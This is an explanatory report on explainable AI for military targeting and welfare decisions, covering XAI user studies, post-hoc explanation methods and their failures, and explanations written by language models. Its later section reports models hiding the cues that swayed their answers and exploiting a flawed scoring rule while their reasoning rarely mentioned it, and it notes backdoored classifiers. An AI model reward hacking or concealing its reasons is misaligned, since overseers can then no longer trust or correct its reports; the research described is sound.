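One of the eleven teams, at Oregon State University, studied the problem in several experiments. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) begins with a study of 124 people who watched a learned system play a simple game, in which it controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw heat maps of what the system was attending to, a second saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each choice, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The participants predicted what the system would do before each of 14 decisions, and at the end they described how it worked.

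Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation described the system significantly better than those who saw neither. The reward bars helped people predict what the system would do more than the heat maps did, but success in every group varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice. Explanations could thus improve people's descriptions of the system without making their predictions reliable.

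The researchers suspected that the system was hard to understand because it had no explicit plan that an explanation could show. They built another, for a version of StarCraft II, that looked ahead through a tree of possible moves, and let 22 students examine its play. The 11 who could see the tree made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the system's reasoning, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw only its immediate options. This suggests that the first group used the explanations more, but not that they were better at judging the system, since a tree of future moves also offers more to comment on.

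The larger improvement came from changing what people did with the explanations. Since the 1970s, American soldiers have held after-action reviews, in which they compare what should have happened with what did and try to learn from the difference. The Oregon State team adapted this into a seven-step procedure for AI. A facilitator describes the domain and the system's objective. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the system records what it did, why, and what to learn from it. The assessor then draws lessons from all the decisions together. The team also had people predict the next few rounds before watching them, so that they could not simply go along with whatever the system did.

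The team then gave the same explanations to two groups of experienced players with no background in machine learning, and asked them to find flaws in the system's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, and the others 6.3. The people using the procedure also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct.

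Both groups had the same explanations, so the procedure must account for the difference. Dodge and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI system is a kind of learning, and that designers should treat explanations as part of a lesson instead of a finished product. This conclusion fits the evidence well, but the evidence comes from players reviewing a game with time to think. A targeting officer cannot work through the procedure's seven steps before each decision. Her unit could do so in training or between missions, which might help her recognise situations in which the system fails.

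### Other uses of explanation

Officials also want explanations for purposes largely unrelated to an operator's next decision. Developers, for example, use them for debugging. DARPA's researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding poisoned image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detectors alone.

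Legal justification instead requires an official to connect the decision to the facts and to a rule that permits it. A faithful account of a Smart Check score might show that an applicant's housing situation pushed her over the threshold, but that would not establish that she had broken any rule. To contest the decision, she needs to know which facts she could correct, but she doesn't need to predict how the model will treat other applicants.

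To assign responsibility after an accident, investigators need records of what the operator saw, which version of the software was running and how long she had to decide. An explanation computed months later from an updated model may describe a system that was not in use at the time. If the screen displayed an explanation, a commander may also blame the operator for missing the error, even when the explanation contained no useful sign of it.

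### Should explanation be a condition of use?

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal argument. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place, so the commander has to judge beforehand whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful. She cannot make that judgement if the weapon is too opaque for her to understand, predict or explain what it will do, and such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

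In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General again called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The proposed ban would not affect a system like Maven when it only recommends targets, because the ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems. The ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making* cites 16 separate preliminary recommendations on those systems, which the organisation sent to the Secretary-General in April 2025.

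One objection is that this argument depends mostly on prediction, not explanation. A commander who could reliably predict a weapon's strikes could judge whether they were lawful without knowing how its software chose them. Explanation without prediction would not be enough. A person who lays a landmine can explain how it works but does not know who will step on it. The ICRC itself counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, and it would restrict the targets, duration and area of operation of even weapons that people can explain.

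The ICRC's wording leaves some doubt about whether a weapon that is predictable but not explainable would be banned. The 2021 recommendation appears to ban it, because it requires understanding, prediction and explanation together. The 2026 paper would ban weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, which might cover only weapons for which people can do none of the three.

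The best reply to the objection is that no set of tests can cover every situation a weapon will be used in. To judge whether good results in one valley will hold in the next, or against an enemy with new camouflage, someone has to know what the weapon responds to. This is a strong argument for explanations during testing and before a mission, but it does not show that the weapon has to produce one for every target.

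Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability is irrelevant to many weapons. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles select targets mainly by speed and heading. Such systems are autonomous but usually contain no AI. Soldiers need to know when these weapons work and when they do not, and ordinary training covers that. A more complex weapon on a mission without human supervision has nobody to read its explanations. If someone does supervise it, they may have only seconds. A short explanation will probably omit something important, and understanding a full one might require an engineer's training.

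Wood thinks that explanations are mainly useful to designers and people investigating faults. For everyone else, he recommends close teamwork between a person and a particular machine, like that between a handler and a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but long experience with it lets him predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist with a sound theory of dogs could. Wood worries that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and put poorly prepared people in charge of a system because it provides explanations. He blames the USS Vincennes crew's shooting down of an airliner on poor teamwork between people and machines, not on a lack of explainable software.

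The comparison with dogs has limits. A software update can make an operator's experience out of date overnight, which does not happen with a dog. A handler also sees the dog's mistakes, while an analyst may never find out whether a distant target was really a launcher. Wood also divides designers from users too sharply. The players who found flaws through after-action review had no AI training, and DARPA always intended drone operators to use explanations between missions. He is more convincing about the moment of attack, since neither Turek nor the Oregon State team reports that explanations help people under the time pressure of combat.

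Another view is that proven reliability is enough to justify trusting a system, as it is for some medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain, and scientists still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors accept these drugs because patients get better. If a machine learning system passes equally demanding tests, the argument goes, insisting on an explanation could deprive people of the more accurate system. This argument is persuasive for a tool that reads handwritten forms, because staff can compare its output with the page and count the errors.

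The reliability view is less persuasive when conditions change or nobody learns the true answer. Most patients resemble the people in a drug trial, but an enemy who learns what a detector responds to will try to hide it, so earlier test results may no longer hold. In welfare cases, the "true" answer may be only another official's opinion, as it was in Smart Check's training data. Supporters of the reliability view can reply that these are reasons to test more often and collect better data, and that an explanation does not supply the missing answers either. That reply is largely right for the operator's purposes.

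A patient can usually refuse a drug, but a benefit claimant cannot refuse an investigation without risking her income. An agency might therefore be justified in using a well-tested system without explaining each output to its caseworkers, and still owe the claimant an explanation of what it decided and why.

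## How post-hoc explanations are computed and where they fail

To explain the output of a model that people cannot interpret directly, an agency's engineers usually apply one of a few standard procedures to the finished model. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are feature attribution methods, which assign each input feature a share of the credit for the output. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. These procedures usually take seconds or minutes, but it is much harder to establish that the explanations are faithful to the model, and some popular methods have done badly in tests.

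### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's outputs around a single case. It needs no access to the system's internals, so an agency could use it on a vendor's product if the product returns scores and the vendor allows thousands of queries for each explanation.

Suppose a detector has given an image a high score for "vehicle". LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the detector on every copy and records the scores. It then looks for a set of weights, one for each patch, that add up to roughly the score the detector gave. In symbols, it chooses the weights w that minimise

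Σ π(z) [f(z) − w·z′]²

where f(z) is the detector's score for a copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches the copy kept. The factor π(z) shrinks as a copy becomes less like the original, so the fit matters most for images close to the one in question. LIME also limits the number of patches it may use, often to about ten. The output is a short list of patches with weights for or against "vehicle". For text, the procedure deletes words instead of patches.

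LIME can expose faults that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and his co-authors examined a model that classified newsgroup posts as being about atheism or Christianity. It was 94 percent accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, it was only 57.3 percent accurate. The researchers also deliberately trained a model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, up from 12 before.

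In another test, the researchers used simple models that relied on no more than ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90 percent of them. This is a good result, but people could already read these models. Researchers can't run the same check on an opaque model because they don't know which words it relies on.

LIME also has limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no single patch contains the reason. If the score is highly nonlinear even among similar images, no fixed set of weights will describe it well. The engineer chooses the size of the patches, the number of copies and how quickly π falls, and each choice can change the explanation. The explanation can also vary between runs because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that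 several sources of uncertainty affect LIME's explanations, but a caseworker who receives a list of reasons would not normally see that uncertainty.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value gives each member the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. For a model, the members are features, meaning inputs such as age or heat:

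φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which those before i are exactly the ones in S.

Take a detector that uses only heat and shape. It scores 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with heat only, 0.3 with shape only and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

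heat = ½ (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

shape = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35

The two numbers sum to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but they don't show that heat and shape interact. Heat alone adds 0.3 and shape alone adds 0.2, which would bring the score only to 0.6. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Another detector in which the features do not interact can receive the same explanation.

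| | Detector with joint effect | Detector without joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with heat only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Score with shape only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Credit to heat | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Credit to shape | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the crew of a launcher hides its heat, the score falls to 0.30 on the detector with the joint effect and 0.45 on the detector without it. With a threshold of 0.4, only the second detector would still mark the launcher. An analyst who had studied the two explanations would have no reason to expect this difference.

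Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only attribution of its kind with three desirable properties. The shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more in every combination with other features. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing up a score, but it does not show that dividing up a score describes the model well.

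SHAP users must also decide how to represent an absent feature, because most models cannot run with a blank input. SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting scores. A common shortcut draws those values without regard to the features that remain. For a welfare model, this might combine a 19-year-old applicant with another person's thirty-year work history, so part of the explanation would come from scores for people who could not exist. If SHAP instead draws only values that fit the known facts, a feature that the model ignores can receive a large share of the credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist for reporting explanations, which still lists correlated features as a failure that SHAP users should disclose.

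The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Smart Check's 15 inputs form 32,768 possible groups, and the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's model form more than 10⁹⁴. The software therefore approximates the Shapley values for large models. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, fits a weighted linear model to a sample of groups, much as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that its estimates approach the Shapley values.

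### Saliency maps

A saliency map shades the parts of an image that most affected a network's score for a label such as "vehicle". The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score through the layers to find this rate for every pixel. It displays large rates as bright spots. This is fast, but it requires access to the network's weights, which a vendor may refuse to provide.

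A gradient map can fail to highlight an obvious feature. If a gun barrel is so clear that the score is already close to its maximum, a slight change to the barrel barely affects the score, so the barrel appears dark on the map. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a blank image, usually black, and gradually turning it into the real one. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. However, if the starting image is black, a pixel that is also black in the real image does not change, so its attribution is zero. If a detector relies on the dark shadow beside a vehicle, a map made with a black starting image could fail to show the analyst that it does.

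Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers, where each number summarises a larger region of the image, so it produces a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network and produces crisp outlines. These outlines look more convincing, but tests have shown that they are much less informative.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only where in an image the evidence is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Similarly, an analyst who sees shading on a gun barrel cannot tell from it whether the detector responded to the barrel's shape or to its contrast with the sand.

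### Counterfactuals

Software produces a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to a case that would give a different result. The invented Smart Check applicant would have scored just below the threshold without the points for housing, so the explanation could be "With a different housing situation, your application would not have been selected."

Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by running the altered case, which is an advantage over LIME and SHAP. If the city has recorded an applicant's housing wrongly, the claim also shows her that the mistake mattered. But lower assets might have had the same effect. To decide which change is "smallest", someone has to compare a sum of money with a move to another home, and the model provides no basis for that comparison. The agency also has to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

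Rudin's example of a counterfactual explanation is a bank telling an applicant that she would have got a loan with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that the explanation doesn't help anyone take account of facts outside the database. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the original decision was right. For images, counterfactuals are often useless without further constraints, because pixel changes too faint to see can change the label.

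### Maps that survive a broken model

A faithful explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map this way. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

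Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, since the values changed sign but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The researchers got similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An analyst who judges maps by eye could therefore see a neat outline of a vehicle and trust a detection model that no longer works.

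Later work has made these failures less clear-cut. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), guided backpropagation passes a reformulated test that uses images containing several objects or parts of objects. One possible reason for the different result is that in a photograph of a single bird, almost any map will outline the bird, whatever the state of the network. The same paper reports randomisation tests on object detectors, which are closer to what an imagery analyst uses. The explanations for one of these detectors, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

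The original problem also persists. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised three layers of an image network and found that the maps from one of its own methods stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. By contrast, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier whose maps changed greatly under the same kind of test. Agencies cannot count on larger models to solve the problem, because *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that greater size does not reliably produce maps that pick out the right part of an image.

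Passing a randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. To test whether the description is correct, researchers often delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how fast the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, warns that the results depend on how large the deleted pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track the score for the predicted answer or the correct one. In an earlier benchmark that the paper describes, researchers retrained the model after each deletion, and several methods did about as well as a random ranking of pixels. A vendor's claim of "high faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test. The 2026 reporting checklist includes a randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability,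 which is a sensible minimum for a contract.

### When the methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

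The researchers turned these concerns into measures and compared six explanation methods. One neural network was trained on data about 4,937 American criminal defendants, each described by seven features. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

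Some of the measures overstate agreement. Any two lists of the top five features out of seven must share at least three, so they always agree on at least 60 percent. The results for images also depended heavily on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, worked with single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

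Two explanation methods can give different results without either being wrong. If a vehicle's engine is very hot, a slight change in temperature may not change the detector's score, so a gradient gives heat almost no importance. SHAP compares the hot engine with typical scenes and gives heat a large share. Both results are accurate, but an operator who sees only one is unlikely to know which comparison it is based on. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they describe the detector faithfully. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit linear models to the detector's scores on images with patches removed, so they may well have the same errors.

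Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study had only about 25 participants, but most had used explanation methods in their work, and a caseworker is unlikely to do better. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. This might make the model easier to explain, but it could also remove a useful warning that the explanations are unreliable. Developers can also deliberately make explanations look innocent, so an auditor should not depend on the ones a developer supplies.

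### The impossibility theorems

The two detectors with the same Shapley values illustrate a more general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can learn from an attribution how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant may want to know whether reporting higher assets would raise her score, or a tester whether a detector ignores the watermark on an image.

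The theorems cover attributions that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's score for this case and its average score over a set of comparison cases, which may be a single blank image. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

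A model with one input shows why this is a problem. Suppose a score depends only on assets, averages 0.3 across all applicants and is 0.6 for one applicant. Completeness requires the attribution to assets to be 0.3, the difference between her score and the average. This means only that she scores above average. Many people would take the positive attribution to mean that slightly more assets would raise her score, but they could easily be wrong, because her score would fall if her assets were already just past the level where the score peaks.

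The main theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user applies any rule that takes the attribution and guesses between two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising and a falling score. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each kind, in the worst case over all the models under consideration. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

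The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the comparison cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave in any chosen way near the case and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption because they can reproduce piecewise linear functions. The proof takes two models that behave differently near the case and changes their behaviour far from it until their attributions match. A linear model cannot be changed far from the case without also changing near it, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

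This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about every real network. The researchers also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests were harsh because they involved questions about individual pixels, which no analyst would ask. The tabular results are more worrying for benefit agencies, because their questions closely resemble the ones in the experiments.

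Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what to find out about a model and then testing for it directly. To learn whether a detector responds to a watermark, a tester can alter the watermark many times and record the scores. In their example, which covers ten features and assumes that the score cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which the model was sensitive, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but 20,000 runs take little computing, and they measure the behaviour that the tester cares about.

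Another response is to assign shared credit to a group of features instead of dividing it among them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this approach and proves that ordinary attributions also fail for very simple functions when even one group of features is correlated. In the detector example, the explanation would assign the whole rise of 0.8 to "heat and shape together". This is less detailed than two separate numbers, but it would not suggest that either feature could produce its share of the rise alone.

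### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, agencies should use models that people can read instead of seeking better post-hoc explanations.

Her central argument is that any explanation simpler than the opaque model it describes must be unfaithful to that model in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If explanations match the model 90 percent of the time, a person who receives one cannot know whether theirs is among the other 10 percent.

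An explanation model can match the original model's outputs and still be wrong about how they were calculated. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A separate explanation model could reproduce many of its predictions by using race, which the original never used. Similarly, an explanation of Smart Check's outputs that cited nationality would have misdescribed the calculation, even though outcomes did differ between nationalities.

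Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two have similar error rates. However, Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complex learned models.

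She also rejects the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that DARPA assumed. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

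Recent evidence mostly supports her on data of this kind. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an Explainable Boosting Machine, the type of model that Amsterdam used, with several opaque ones. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.843, and the best opaque model scored 0.844. The first processed about 88,000 people in a tenth of a second, while the second took more than 19 minutes. This is only one health survey, though, and interpretable models have been less accurate in other comparisons. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. It also describes research on public policy problems that found no direct trade-off, but found that interpretable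 models were not inherently easier to explain.

The accuracy and training time of an interpretable model depend on which one an agency tries. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all of its test data and matched opaque models on some. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and the results also imply that the older models were less accurate than an interpretable model could be. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the shortest models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could lead to someone losing their liberty. The same reasoning applies when a flawed model could lead to a family losing income.

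Some officials defend secrecy by arguing that people who know the rules will exploit them. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the thing it measures does, so that people who try to raise a credit score end up paying their debts. This is a fair answer for credit, but it does not work for a target detector, because an enemy can fool one without becoming less of a threat.

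The strongest reply to Rudin is that her approach does not suit images or language. Her evidence comes mostly from tabular data, where each entry has a meaning of its own. A single pixel's brightness has none, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a short scoring table is poorly suited to either. Rudin recognises that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes one attempt, a classifier that shows the role of each image patch. But an analyst who knows which patch mattered still has to guess what the network responded to within it. Saliency maps have the same weakness. For now, the reply is therefore largely right about imagery analysis. Systems that generate language can give their reasons in prose, but those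 explanations need separate tests.

Post-hoc explanations can still help find faults in such systems, as LIME did with the snow. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the equipment and not the disease, and concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A tester who finds a suspicious pattern this way can confirm it by altering the images, but a claimant who receives a single unfaithful explanation usually has no way to check it.

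Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. M-25-21 encourages more explainable models "where possible" but gives agencies no way to determine when they are possible. Rudin's weaker rule would provide one with modest effort, at least for benefit claims and other decisions based on tabular data.

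## Explanations written by language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a caseworker asks one why an application looks suspicious, it will produce reasons in fluent prose. These reasons are much easier to read than a list of weights or a shaded image, so agencies may well prefer them.

SHAP and LIME, despite their faults, measure how a model's score changes when its input is altered. A language model's written explanation involves no such measurement. The model generates words that plausibly follow the question and the answer, and in its training text, sensible reasons usually accompany a decision. The reasons it gives may be true, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes such explanations as plausible narratives rather than genuine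 insights into how the model works.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Suppose a language model assesses an applicant's file and a caseworker then asks it to explain its answer. The model generates its reasons from the file and the answer it has already given, so those reasons cannot have influenced the answer. A model that flagged an application because of a foreign surname could then cite a gap in the bank statements, and the caseworker would find a real gap when she checked.

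Developers also train models to write out reasoning, often at length, before they answer. Given a file x, the model draws the reasoning r from P(r | x), then the answer y from P(y | x, r). The reasoning can help the model reach the answer, as intermediate lines do in a long multiplication. But the answer is still conditioned on the file as well as the reasoning, so the surname can affect it without appearing in the reasoning.

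Some explanations combine prose with feature attribution by having a language model turn SHAP values into a paragraph, which is at best as faithful as the values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that high-quality text of this kind did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks but did raise self-reported confidence, as did text with no useful content. When the data differed from what the underlying model had been trained on, the text made it harder for a language model acting as judge to spot unreliable predictions. Human judges might do better.

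### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so they test its explanations by introducing a reason themselves. They ask a question, add a cue that suggests a particular answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If a cue changes 40 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention it in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. Careful testers also allow for answers that would have switched by chance.

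An agency could run this test itself on old benefit files. It could add a note that a neighbour suspects fraud, then check how often the note changes the model's recommendation and how often it appears in the model's stated reasons.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, with prompts that contained a cue towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "(A)", and in another, the user suggested an answer. The cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue. On questions about ambiguous situations, the models sometimes chose the person who fit a social stereotype and justified the choice with other details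 of the story.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, repeated the exercise with models that reason before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes tests with six kinds of hint, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flawed scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the settings their reasoning referred to it less than 2 percent of the time, so a supervisor who read only the reasoning would almost certainly have missed it.

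These rates come from tests with simple hints, which a model can follow without writing anything down, so they measure omission where it is easiest. They do not mean that three quarters of a model's reasoning is false. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used harder clues that models could exploit only by working through them in text, and the reasoning nearly always showed that they had done so. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore more useful for long calculations than for snap judgements. But a model can be swayed by a surname or a neighbour's accusation without calculating anything, so the influences that would worry a benefits agency most are among the easiest to leave out.

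The rates also do not carry over to newer models, which can be better or worse. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that an overseer could rely on it less to detect what the model was doing.

Even true reasons can mislead the person who has to act on them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of denied requests, including requests denied on several grounds. Someone who is told of only one ground and fixes it will be refused again on another. The researchers asked three language models to rate 2,800 explanations each. The models gave 84 to 89 percent of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons, but these ratings barely distinguished advice that would work from advice that would not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked instead whether changing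 exactly the stated facts would reverse the decision, two of the models scored 0.97 and 0.92, and the third 0.67. An agency that checks its refusal letters only for truth could therefore approve many that lead claimants to make changes that won't reverse the decision.

### The MIT Solve experiment

A language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but they might still help if they prompted people to think harder. Lane and colleagues, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, tested this on a real decision that MIT Solve's staff make when they screen out weak applications to its competitions for social enterprises. They randomly chose 48 of the 531 submissions to its 2024 health equity challenge and had 228 people decide which should go forward.

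Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission on each of five criteria, or that recommendation with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each submission. Lane and colleagues had the model write out reasoning and a short explanation before it gave a score, but they warn that this text is not a record of how it actually reached its decision. They also set the pass mark at 75 percent on every criterion so that more than half of the submissions would fail. A submission that scored 70 percent on one criterion therefore failed because of this cut-off, whatever reasons the model wrote.

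People with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than people without it. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the model's recommendation. People in the first column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often decisions made without it matched it anyway.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
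| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Model recommended rejection | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Model recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Seeing the model's recommendation raised agreement with it by 19 points, and seeing its reasons as well added only two more. The reasons mattered mainly on two criteria that MIT Solve's staff regard as subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. On those criteria, people followed the model 12 points more often when they saw reasons. On factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, the reasons made no significant difference.

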